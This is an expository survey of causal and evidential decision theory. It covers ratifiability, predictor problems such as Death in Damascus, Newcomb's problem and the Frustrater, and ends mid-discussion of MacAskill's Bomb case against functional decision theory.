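Schwarz treats indecision as a real state of mind, which leads to one act or another by something like chance. A predictor might then foresee how the indecision will end. Suppose that, in the version without a fare, Death foresees where Tereza will go, whether she decides to go there or ends up there through indecision. If she remains undecided, she is sure to die, so indecision is worth 0. But she does not know where Death is, so by her present beliefs choosing either city outright would be worth 5. Both definite choices look better than indecision, but each undermines itself as before, so neither they nor indecision is stable.

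This doesn't conflict with Halpern's theorem, because Death's foresight violates the first assumption. That assumption requires that, in the state where Death is in Aleppo, leaving the matter to chance gives Tereza some probability of ending up in Damascus and living, but here that probability is zero.

In Schwarz's sharper version, Death is infallible about people who are undecided but only 60% accurate about people who choose outright. Tereza therefore has a 40% chance of surviving if she chooses a city outright and no chance if she stays undecided. Neither choice is ratifiable, but arguably she should choose a city anyway, because she knows that whatever counts against one choice would have counted equally against the other. Schwarz is unsure. Perhaps every option is forbidden in such a case, perhaps decision theory offers no guidance, or perhaps agents need a backup rule for problems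 without equilibria.

A commenter replied that an equilibrium does exist if the theorist lists indecision as a third option, worth 0 wherever Death is. In that equilibrium, each city has a probability of one half and indecision has a probability of zero. But indecision is being split evenly between the cities, so the theory would both require and forbid the same state. The commenter concluded that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agreed, but thought that indecision could still be the *solution* to a decision problem, and that a theory recommending it has to count any penalties it brings.

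### Evidential agents who deliberate

Skyrms showed that deliberation does not generally bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tries to reconcile them with a different model of how an agent's act becomes weaker evidence as she deliberates. In Skyrms's model, the conditional probabilities depend on how sure she is of her choice. Huttegger instead lets them converge during deliberation at a rate that isn't tied to her certainty. Once they are equal, evidential value and causal expected utility are the same, and the evidential agent ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger claims only a limited reconciliation, since the theories can still conflict if the agent expects not to be fully effective.

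Khan finds that the method does not carry over to Death in Damascus. Let s be the probability that Death predicted Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and f the probability that he did given that she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

and fleeing has the higher value exactly when s + f is less than 0.9. The natural way for s and f to meet is halfway, with one rising as fast as the other falls. Their sum then never changes, so whichever act has the higher value at the start still has it at the end. If Death is 99% accurate about both acts, the sum is 1 and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay, as the correct-prediction rule recommends. If he is 99% accurate about people who stay but only 80% accurate about people who flee, the sum is 0.81 and she becomes certain that she will flee.

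Newcomb's problem avoids this because taking one box has the higher value only while the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities exceeds 0.001, and the difference is zero when they meet. In Death in Damascus, an evidential agent reaches the causal theorist's mixed act only if she starts there or her probabilities follow a special route at exactly the right speed. Khan reasonably calls this reconciliation forced. *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020) raises a similar worry about causal deliberation, since a decision problem can leave some features of that deliberation undetermined.

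### Two boxes at a dollar each

Unlike Death in Damascus, some problems offer the agent a safe act. In those problems, the correct-prediction rule gives a clear answer that causal decision theorists have trouble accepting.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two closed boxes. A buyer may buy one of them for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. She is right 75% of the time, and he has no way of randomising that she can't predict. His net payoffs are as follows.

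| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy box 1** | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| **Buy box 2** | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| **Buy neither** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On the diagonal, buying either box loses a dollar and buying neither costs nothing, so the correct-prediction rule is to walk away. This is also the act with the highest evidential value. A box that the buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time, so on average he loses

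$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

The advice to walk away holds up as long as the seller is right about buyers more than two-thirds of the time.

None of the three acts is ratifiable. If the buyer supposes that he buys one box, the other probably has the money. If he supposes that he walks away, both boxes are probably full. A causal decision theorist will prefer buying a box to walking away, whatever he believes about where the money is. At most one box is empty, so the probabilities that the two boxes contain money add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, but he loses 25 cents on average when he buys it.

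Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, that the purchase will lose him $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

Neal wonders whether an argument that certain other prediction problems are unrealisable might also rule out such a seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller needs very little skill. If she can guess which box the buyer will take 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the other one. He will think that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.12, but the box he buys will be worth 90 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in similar games. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors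 program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

If the buyer tosses a coin whose result the seller cannot foresee, and so takes each box with probability 1/2, he gains at least 50 cents on average, and this mixed act is ratifiable. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects him to randomise, no act is ratifiable, as in Halpern's example. Cooper and colleagues describe an equivalent policy for a seller who can simulate the buyer, in which she runs four simulations and leaves both boxes empty unless all four make the same choice.

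In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that a causal decision theorist has to buy a box. Schwarz argues that the buyer should act on his beliefs at the time of choice. No purchase is stable given those beliefs, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an evidential decision theorist who walks away. If she can foresee it, the problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz finds walking away intuitively better than buying in that case, but the ratifiability test does not select it.

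Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, and suggest one way of saving much of the theory. The buyer could take several sets of probabilities seriously and judge each act by the least favourable one. Each box looks bad under some set in which it may well be empty, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every set. The drawback is that he turns down both boxes in the original offer while knowing that at least one is full.

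### The Frustrater

The philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published a similar case in 2019, in which a guaranteed gain replaces the option to walk away. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the *Frustrater*, has distributed $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, it put all the money in the other. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

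| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| **Take B** | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| **Take the envelope** | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The correct-prediction rule picks the envelope, which pays $40 when correctly predicted, while either box pays nothing. Spencer and Wells also think that the agent should take the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors are evenly divided, each box has an evidential value of only $7.50. If the predictor were equally accurate for each act, the envelope would have the highest evidential value unless that accuracy fell below about 47%.

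Yet the envelope is never the best act by causal expected utility. The boxes hold $100 between them whatever the Frustrater predicted, so their causal expected utilities add up to 100, and at least one of them is 50 or more. Neither box is ratifiable, because an agent who supposes that she takes one expects the money to be in the other. If she has a fair coin that the Frustrater can't predict, using it to choose between the boxes is ratifiable. When a causal agent deliberates in Skyrms's way, her probability of taking the envelope falls to zero.

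Solomon thinks that the attraction of the envelope is really a dislike of risk. The calculations so far have all been risk-neutral, so that a 50% chance of $100 counts the same as a certain $50. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent may give less weight to the better outcomes of a gamble. She starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Let r(p) = p², and suppose that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Box A pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so it is worth

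50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

and so is box B. The envelope is worth 40, and she takes it without relying on any evidential reasoning. If she deliberates to equilibrium, with a Frustrater that is right 90% of the time, she ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope and indifferent between all three options. Causal decision theorists who think such risk aversion irrational can dismiss the intuition for the envelope as the same mistake that people make about ordinary lotteries.

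Solomon's reply makes the envelope a permissible choice for some cautious agents, but it does not make it ratifiable. If the same agent supposes she takes the envelope, she should be 90% sure that the Frustrater predicted this and put $50 in each box. Box A is then worth 50 × 0.95² + 50 × 0.05² = 45.25 even by her cautious standard, which is more than the envelope's 40. Solomon accepts that anyone sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will prefer a box.

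Spencer later added a preliminary choice, much like the Monday offer. The agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. A risk-neutral causal agent expects that in the second room she would take a box and probably find it empty, so she takes the $35, even though the envelope in the second room is guaranteed to contain $40. A cautious agent who expects to take the envelope enters the second room. But a causal decision theorist who considers such caution irrational can't give that answer, and Solomon concedes that risk aversion does not obviously explain why settling for the $35 seems wrong.

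## Several ratifiable acts, and good acts that are not ratifiable

No pure act is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, but some other problems have more than one ratifiable act. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, the agent gets 1 if the demon correctly predicts Act 1, 2 if it correctly predicts Act 2, and nothing if it predicts wrongly. Both acts are ratifiable, and each prediction is *self-fulfilling*, since an agent who believed it would have reason to make it true. The agent therefore needs something other than ratifiability to choose between the acts.

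### Choosing among ratifiable acts

A causal decision theorist could simply act on her current probabilities. Let x be her probability that the demon predicted Act 1. Act 1 is then worth x and Act 2 is worth 2(1 − x), so Act 1 looks better whenever x is above 2/3. If the demon is perfect and she is initially 90% sure she will do Act 1, then x is 0.9, so she does Act 1 and gets 1.

Deliberating in the way Skyrms proposed does not help her. If she starts out more than 2/3 confident that she will do Act 1, that act looks better to her, so she becomes more confident that she will do it, which makes it look better still, until she is certain. If she starts out less than 2/3 confident, she ends up choosing Act 2.

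Schwarz describes a rule on which the agent chooses the ratifiable act with the highest evidential value, regardless of the starting point. Act 1 has an evidential value of 1 and Act 2 has a value of 2, so the agent chooses Act 2. The rule is one way to add a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory, a popular idea in the early 1980s. Schwarz also points to similar proposals by Skyrms and by Arntzenius, who developed *deliberational decision theory* to deal with unstable advice.

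An agent who starts deliberating with equal probabilities avoids the worse act in the Nice Demon, but Schwarz thinks it is easy to find problems in which this method fails. Suppose Act 1 pays 1.5 whatever the demon predicted. Both acts are still ratifiable. At equal probabilities, the expected payoff is 1.5 for Act 1 and 1 for Act 2, so deliberation leads her to Act 1, and she gets 1.5 when she could have had 2.

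What counts as an even start also depends on how she divides up her options. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, describes a fairy godmother who leaves a cake, worth 10, in whichever of two cities she expects the agent to visit. She is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. If a is the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo, then

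U(Aleppo) = 5a + 1

U(Damascus) = 9 − 5a

and Aleppo is better when a is above 0.8. With one road to each city, an even start favours Damascus. If five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus, an agent who gives every road the same probability starts with a at 5/6, and Aleppo comes out ahead. It is hard to see why the number of roads should matter.

Perhaps she should disregard what she already expects to do. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, imagines that a nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects him to take. He has evidence that he is 75% likely to take box A, perhaps because 75% of people like him do. Taking box A costs $10. By his present probabilities, box A is worth about $65 and box B about $25. Pruss still thinks he should take box B, because he will almost certainly find $100 in whichever box he chooses and so has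 no reason to pay the fee. Schwarz agreed in a comment on the post and advised ignoring any prior evidence about one's choice.

Gallow supports this with an argument about intentions. An agent who expects to go to Aleppo can become confident that she will go to Damascus just by forming the intention to go there, and forming that intention isn't irrational. Once she has formed it, causal decision theory permits her to go to Damascus. Gallow thinks that if each step is permissible when she comes to it, it should be permissible to take both.

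A causal theorist can reject that last principle. By the agent's present beliefs, the cake is probably in Aleppo, and forming the intention would change her belief about where the cake is without moving it. This was Rabinowicz's reason for relying on present beliefs. It is less convincing if what the agent expects to do is unconnected to what she does. An evidential decision theorist will go to Damascus because it has the higher evidential value, 9 against 6, however likely she first thought she was to go to Aleppo. Her initial expectation is then no evidence of where the cake is, but if she was more than 80% confident that she would go to Aleppo, her choice is still irrational by causal decision theory.

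*A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes a case, *Middle Knowledge*, that is harder for the view that any self-supporting plan is good enough. An agent can go through a door on the left, which leads to $7, or a door on the right, which leads to a black box and a white box, of which she may take one. A psychologist knows which box the agent would take if she went right, and has put $10 in it. The agent expects to go left and has no idea which box she would otherwise have taken, so by her present beliefs, going right and taking the black box is worth $5, as is going right and taking the white box. Going left is therefore her best plan, given that she expects to follow it. But if she went right, the box she took would contain $10.

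The difficulty disappears if "go right" counts as an option without specifying a box. Schwarz's rule also avoids it, because if we suppose that she goes right and takes the black box, that box contains the $10.

### When the highest value is only good news

Schwarz's rule can go wrong when part of the payoff is outside the agent's control. Suppose smoking a cigarette is worth 10 to *smoke-lovers* and −20 to everyone else, while not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. The agent does not know whether she is a smoke-lover. If she smokes, she will be certain that she is, and if she does not, she will think it 50% likely.

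Smoking is ratifiable because, supposing she smokes, smoking is worth 10 and not smoking is worth 0. Not smoking is also ratifiable because, supposing she does not smoke, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. The rule favours smoking, by 10 to 0.

Suppose she would hate to be a smoke-lover, so that being one lowers her utility by 1,000 whether or not she smokes. On either supposition, this lowers the value of both acts by the same amount, so both are still ratifiable. But the evidential value of smoking is now 10 − 1,000 = −990, and that of not smoking is −500, so the rule favours not smoking. Not smoking does nothing to stop her from being a smoke-lover, and only lets her remain unsure whether she is one. This is the "managing the news" that Lewis complained about, and the ratifiability test does not prevent it when both acts pass.

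She could instead use causal expected utility to choose among the ratifiable acts, so that the 1,000 no longer affects the comparison. But she would need to decide which probabilities to use. Her present probabilities bring back the difficulty in the Nice Demon, and the ones she would have after choosing depend on which act she chooses.

Pruss suggests comparing the acts by how far each one beats the other on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. With two acts a and b, let

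d(a) = U(a | a) − U(b | a)

and choose the act with the larger d. For the smoker, d is 10 for smoking and 5 for not smoking, with or without the 1,000. In the Nice Demon, Act 2 wins by 2 to 1. In Pruss's own problem, d is about $110 for the free box and $90 for the one with a fee. In Newcomb's problem, d is $1,000 for taking both boxes and −$1,000 for taking one, so the proposal agrees with causal decision theory there.

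Pruss then found that the philosopher David James Barnett had already published an equivalent theory, called *graded ratifiability*, in 2022. Pruss remained dissatisfied with the theory. His own formula covers only choices between two acts, but some of the hardest problems for ratifiability involve three acts.

### One ratifiable act, and a bad one

Suppose that a perfect predictor has fixed these payoffs:

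| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do A** | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| **Do B** | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| **Do C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither A nor B is ratifiable, because if the agent supposes that she does one, the other would have paid 100. C is the only ratifiable pure act, because if she supposes that she does C, A and B would have paid nothing. C pays 1, whereas everyone who does A or B gets 90. The correct-prediction rule and evidential decision theory both favour A and B equally. So does causal decision theory if the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, since A and B are then worth about 63.3 each and C about 0.33.

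Skyrms had published a problem of this kind in 1984. The agent picks one of three shells, one of which always hides $1. If the predictor expected her to take that shell, it left the other two empty. Otherwise it put $9 under the shell it expected her to take and $10 under the third. Taking the certain dollar is the only ratifiable act.

In the table, A fails the test because B would have paid 10 more. It seems absurd to avoid that shortfall by doing C and ending up with 89 less. In his exchange with Schwarz, Pruss gave an argument for this judgement, using three boxes with the following contents:

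| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box A** | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| **Box B** | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| **Box C** | $0 | $0 | $1 |

Again only C is ratifiable. Now suppose that box A contains only $51 and box B only $50 whenever the predictor expected the agent to take either of them. Taking box A is now ratifiable, and it is the best of the ratifiable acts, so C is the wrong choice. But the change improved none of the other boxes and left box C as it was. If C had been the right choice before, it should still be right, so it was not the right choice before.

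The argument assumes that making the alternatives to an act worse cannot turn it from the right choice into a wrong one. A defender of ratifiability could deny this, because reducing the payoffs in the other boxes also removed the reason for switching from box A to box B. But she would then be saying that the agent should take $1 when the other boxes pay more and refuse it when they pay less.

### Mixing the two good acts

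If the agent can randomise, she need not settle for C. Suppose she chooses between A and B with a fair coin whose result the predictor cannot foresee, and that each prediction is then equally likely. Both A and B are worth

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95

and C is worth 0, so tossing the coin is ratifiable. One other mix also passes the test, in which A and B have a probability of 1/192 each and C has the rest, but it is worth slightly less than 1. Schwarz's rule selects the fair coin. In Pruss's three-box problem, taking box A with a probability of 60% and box B with a probability of 40% is ratifiable, and worth $120.

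Skyrms's deliberation usually leads to the same result. An agent who gives A and B equal probability ends up evenly divided between them unless she starts out about 99% sure that she will do C.

Schwarz considers whether mixed acts are always available. They might be if an agent strictly chooses among states of mind rather than outward acts. Deciding to go to Aleppo, for example, involves hiring a horse and telling friends, but the agent might still not get there. If states of decision are options, then states of partial decision, which rule out some acts and leave others open, are naturally options too. The agent could then choose to be undecided between A and B without needing a coin. Schwarz finds this attractive because it removes the main objections to ratifiability, but is not entirely convinced, since a predictor might punish indecision or the agent might dislike leaving things open.

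Suppose the predictor does punish randomising, by treating anyone who is going to randomise as if they were going to do C. An agent who supposes that she mixes A and B then expects to get 0 from either act and 1 from C, so no mix is ratifiable and C is again the only ratifiable act. If the predictor can instead foresee how the coin will land, an agent who tosses it always gets 90. But when she supposes that she tosses it, she doesn't know the result, so A and B each look worth 95, which is more than 90, and tossing the coin is not ratifiable. In both versions, an agent who insists on a ratifiable act gets 1, while people who do A or B outright get 90.

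### Should a rational choice have to be ratifiable?

Harper treated ratifiability as a requirement, even though it leaves some problems without a recommended act. In the three-act problem, however, C meets the requirement even when mixing is not allowed, so Harper would have to accept C or give up the requirement.

Joyce does not face this choice, because he allows an agent to do something she expects to regret. If deliberation leaves her evenly divided between A and B, she may do either. She knows that once she has settled on A, she will regret losing the 10 she would have gained by doing B, but she also knows that she would lose far more by doing C.

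In 1985, Rabinowicz thought that the stability of a choice should have some weight, though not decisive weight. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, dropped this view and held that stability gives the agent no reason for or against any option. The three-act problem counts against Harper's requirement, but it does not show which of Rabinowicz's two views is right, because C's stability might give it a small advantage even if A and B are better overall.

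Cases involving free evidence give some support to ratifiability. A rational agent should presumably be willing to look at free, relevant evidence before deciding. But causal decision theory sometimes recommends refusing to look, when looking is itself a sign of something the agent cares about. The following is a version of a case Patrick Maher described in 1990.

Professor Finkelstein has placed a coin in a black box, and the agent may bet that it is heads up. The bet wins 1 if the coin is heads up and loses 2 if it is tails up. Before deciding whether to bet, she may look at a coin in a white box, which matches the one in the black box 80% of the time. Finkelstein predicted whether she would look, and he is right 90% of the time both about people who look and about people who do not. He placed the coin in the black box heads up if he expected her to look and tails up if he expected her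 not to.

At first she thinks that she is as likely to look as not, so heads has a probability of 50%. If she looked, that alone would make her 90% sure of heads. Seeing tails in the white box would lower this to 69%, and the bet is favourable at anything above 67%, so she would bet whatever she saw. By her present probabilities, always betting is worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

while not looking, and then not betting, is worth 0. She therefore refuses the free evidence, because she does not trust the beliefs that looking would give her.

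But if she supposes that she looks, the coin is 90% likely to be heads, and betting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Looking is ratifiable, as is gathering free evidence in general, provided that she updates her beliefs properly and that her final act is not itself a further sign of the state. If she supposes that she looks, she expects to choose the best act given what she sees. On average, this cannot be worse than doing one fixed act regardless of what she would have seen, which is all she can do without looking.

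An agent who requires ratifiability never has to refuse free evidence, but she does not always have to accept it. In the Finkelstein case, refusing is also ratifiable, because if she refuses, the coin is probably tails and looking would have led her into a bet worth −1.7. Schwarz's rule favours looking, by 0.7 to 0. Graded ratifiability favours refusing, because refusing has a d of 1.7 and looking has a d of 0.7. Anyone who thinks she ought to look therefore has a reason to prefer Schwarz's rule, despite its answer about the smoker.

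### Weighing how far each act falls short

Graded ratifiability does better in the three-act problem. Barnett extended it to larger choices by comparing acts two at a time. The agent prefers a to b if a's lead over b, on the supposition that she does a, is greater than b's lead over a, on the supposition that she does b. The difference between the two leads is

N(a, b) = [U(a | a) − U(b | a)] − [U(b | b) − U(a | b)].

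In the three-act problem, A leads C by 90 if she supposes she does A, and C leads A by 1 if she supposes she does C, so N(A, C) is 89. N(B, C) is also 89, and A and B tie. She prefers both A and B to C without having to mix them.

Graded ratifiability also helps when no act is ratifiable. In a problem from Pruss, box A contains $60 if the predictor expected the agent to take box B and $10 otherwise, while box B contains $50 if the predictor expected box A and nothing otherwise. Pruss thinks box A is the right choice because the problem is like a symmetrical one with an extra $10 in box A. Graded ratifiability also favours box A. With a perfect predictor, an agent who takes box A gets $40 less than box B contains, and an agent who takes box B gets $60 less than box A contains. In Gallow's version of the Frustrater, the agent can take a guaranteed $40 or one of two boxes, and an 80% accurate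 predictor leaves $40 in each box if it expected the agent to take the guaranteed sum. Graded ratifiability favours the guaranteed sum, because an agent who takes it can expect $2 less than either box would give, while an agent who takes a box can expect $26 less than the guaranteed sum.

But comparing acts in pairs can make the agent's preferences cyclic. Gallow's example has three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two boxes. The predictor put $50 in R if it predicted P, $150 in P if it predicted Q, or $100 in Q if it predicted R, and left the rest empty.

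If the agent supposes that she takes P, she expects $15 from P and $10 from Q, so P is better by $5. If she supposes that she takes Q, she expects $120 from P and $10 from Q, so P is better by $110. N(P, Q) is therefore 5 + 110 = 115. Similarly, N(Q, R) = 80 and N(R, P) = 15, so she would prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

Gallow considers such preferences irrational and resolves the circle by giving priority to the stronger reasons. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from the largest N to the smallest, then works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a circle with those she has already kept. Here she keeps the preferences for P over Q and for Q over R and strikes out the one for R over P, so she takes P. If two reasons are equally strong, she can list those preferences in either order, and any act that comes out on top under at least one order is permissible.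 Gallow took the idea from a voting method by the economist Nicolaus Tideman.

Gallow's theory depends on a distinction between two kinds of evidence that an act can provide. An act can be evidence about how good the agent's situation already is, for example whether Newcomb's opaque box contains the million, and Gallow agrees with causal theorists that the agent should ignore this. An act can also be evidence about how much better or worse it makes things than another act would have, and Gallow thinks the agent should take this into account. N measures only the second kind, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

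The theory sometimes favours a dominated act. In a case by Spencer and Wells, the agent points to a black box or a white box and gets its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to point to. It is always right about people who point with their left hand, but right only half the time about people who point with their right. Pointing with the right hand costs $1. Whatever the predictor did, pointing to a given box with the left hand therefore pays $1 more than pointing to it with the right. But people who use their left hand get nothing, while people who use their right hand get $49 on average. For Gallow, the agent has a reason of strength 2 to prefer the left hand to the right for the same box, and a reason of strength 98 to prefer right-handed pointing at either box to left-handed pointing at the other. These reasons form a circle, and the theory follows the stronger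 ones, so it favours pointing with the right hand.

This answer seems right, but it is awkward for two-boxers, whose best-known argument is that taking both boxes pays more whatever the predictor did. If they accept Gallow's theory, they have to say that this reason is decisive in Newcomb's problem only because no stronger set of reasons overrides it.

### Stable advice and the sure-thing principle

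Gallow's theory, Schwarz's rule and evidential decision theory all give advice that depends on the payoffs and on the probabilities of the predictions given each act, but not on how likely the agent thinks she is to do each act. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls such theories *stable* if they also rank all the acts consistently, and proves that no plausible stable theory can satisfy a principle that goes back to Savage.

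The *sure-thing principle* applies to a state that the agent's choice cannot influence. If two acts are equally good supposing the state does not obtain, she can compare them supposing only that it does. For example, someone offered a bet on the world ending tonight will exchange no money if it ends, so she need only consider whether the bet is good if the world survives.

Gallow assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, so she treats an expected payoff like a certain payoff of the same size. He also assumes that she should never do an act whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. The proof uses two acts, A and B. Whichever she chooses, there is a 10% chance that no prediction was made, in which case A yields 1 and B yields 0. Otherwise, a perfect predictor predicted her choice, and an act yields 1 if the predictor expected the other act and 0 if not.

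1. If there was no prediction, A is better.
2. If there was a prediction, the two acts are mirror images of each other, so a stable theory has to rank them equally.
3. By the sure-thing principle, A is therefore better overall.
4. On the supposition that the agent does A, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9. On the supposition that she does B, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.
5. The principle also implies that the ranking stays the same if we add the same number to both values on one supposition, or multiply both by the same positive number. Subtracting 0.1 from the values on the supposition of A, and dividing by 0.8, changes them to 0 and 1.
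6. The acts are now mirror images again, so a stable theory has to rank them equally. This contradicts the third step.

The fifth step is the least obvious. Suppose that doing A is evidence for some further state in which both acts have the same payoff. Under the sure-thing principle, the agent can ignore that state. But including it moves the values of both acts, on the supposition of A, towards that payoff and narrows the gap between them. If including the state doesn't change the ranking, then shifting the two values together or changing the size of the gap can't change it either.

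Graded ratifiability violates the principle at this step because it depends on the size of the gap. In the fourth step, A falls short of B by 0.8 and B falls short of A by 1, so A is better. After the rescaling, both fall short by 1, so they tie. An agent who follows the theory may therefore prefer an act partly because doing it suggests that little is at stake, even though the act does not lower the stakes. This is uncomfortably close to managing the news, which Gallow set out to avoid.

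Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, but it is unstable. In Gallow's *Three Doors*, door P always pays $100 and door X always loses $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to choose X, and nothing otherwise. An agent who is 99.5% sure that she will choose X values Q at about $100.50, so causal decision theory recommends Q. If she follows this advice, she gets nothing. She could have worked this out beforehand, since she had no reason to choose X, and Q pays nothing unless she chooses X. Gallow thinks that anyone who wants stable advice should reason this way, choose P, and give up the sure-thing principle.

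## Acting after the prediction has been revealed

If the agent learns the prediction before she acts, causal and evidential decision theory rank her acts the same way. Once she is certain that the predictor predicted p, she gives p a probability of 1 whichever act she is considering, so the evidential value and the causal expected utility of act a are both u(a, p). She compares the payoffs in column p of the table, and an act is ratifiable if its payoff is the highest in that column. An agent who follows the correct-prediction rule still compares u(a, a) for every a, even though u(p, p) is the only one of those payoffs she can still get.

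### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind would give her no further evidence that the million is there.

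Some people would still take only one box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applies when the boxes are transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. Schwarz thinks it is uncontroversial that anyone who can commit before the prediction should do so. But committing, in this sense, means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. An agent who has not done this still has a decision to make when she sees the boxes.

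A *policy* assigns an act to each thing the agent might see. In this problem she might see a full box or an empty one, and she has two possible acts, so there are four policies. A perfect predictor can show her a full box only if she will then take just one box, and an empty box only if she will then take both.

| Policy | What a perfect predictor can show her | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take one box** | A full box | $1,000,000 |
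| **Always take both** | An empty box | $1,000 |
| **Take one if full, both if empty** | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| **Take both if full, one if empty** | Neither | No consistent outcome |

An agent with the last policy falsifies any prediction she is shown. If she sees the million, the predictor expected her to take one box, and she takes both. If she sees an empty box, it expected her to take both, and she takes only the empty one. Even a predictor that knows her policy perfectly can avoid a mistake only by hiding what is in the boxes or refusing to play.

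The problem therefore has to specify which situation the predictor considers. Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when it expects that the agent would take only that box if she saw it full. Every policy then has a definite outcome. The contrary agent sees an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing. The predictor was right about what she would have done if the box had been full.

### Announcements that need to be true only once

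A predictor might also announce whether the agent will succeed. Chris Leong, in *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, discusses a betting problem in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before the agent bets, an infallible oracle tells her whether she will win her bet. The Red Sox look better whichever answer she hears, because a winning bet on them pays 2 instead of 1 and a losing bet costs 1 instead of 2. Yet always betting on the Red Sox loses 0.7 per game on average, while always betting on the Yankees gains 0.7.

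Leong traces the mistake to the assumption that the announcement would also have been true if the bettor had bet the other way. The oracle has to be right only about the bet she makes. If the Yankees are going to win and she would bet on them after hearing "you will win", the oracle can truthfully tell her that she will win. But if she would instead bet on the Red Sox after hearing "you will win", and on the Yankees after hearing "you will lose", either announcement would be false.

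Leong thinks this weakens the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the oracle would have announced something else to someone who was going to bet differently. A causal decision theorist can accept the example without accepting that conclusion. Once the agent has heard the announcement, betting the other way would make it false but would not change what she heard. The faulty argument for betting on the Red Sox holds the *truth* of the announcement fixed, much as Nozick's relabelled table held fixed that the predictor was right.

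### The Bomb case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, a version of the logical decision theory described on Arbital. The agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results if the function returned it everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's simulation of her. She therefore takes one box even when she can see the million.

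In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill (2019) describes a case in which this way of thinking leads to a horrible death. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She made her prediction by simulating the agent, and she errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

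Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars.

| | Predictor predicted Left | Predictor predicted Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Left** | $0 | −D |
| **Take Right** | −$100 | −$100 |

Before she reads the note, both predictions are self-fulfilling. If she believed the predictor had predicted Left, she would take Left and save $100. If she believed the predictor had predicted Right, she would take Right and pay $100 to stay alive. The correct-prediction rule selects Left, because u(Left, Left) is $0 and u(Right, Right) is −$100.

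With an error rate of e, the evidential values at this stage are

V(Left) = −eD

V(Right) = −100

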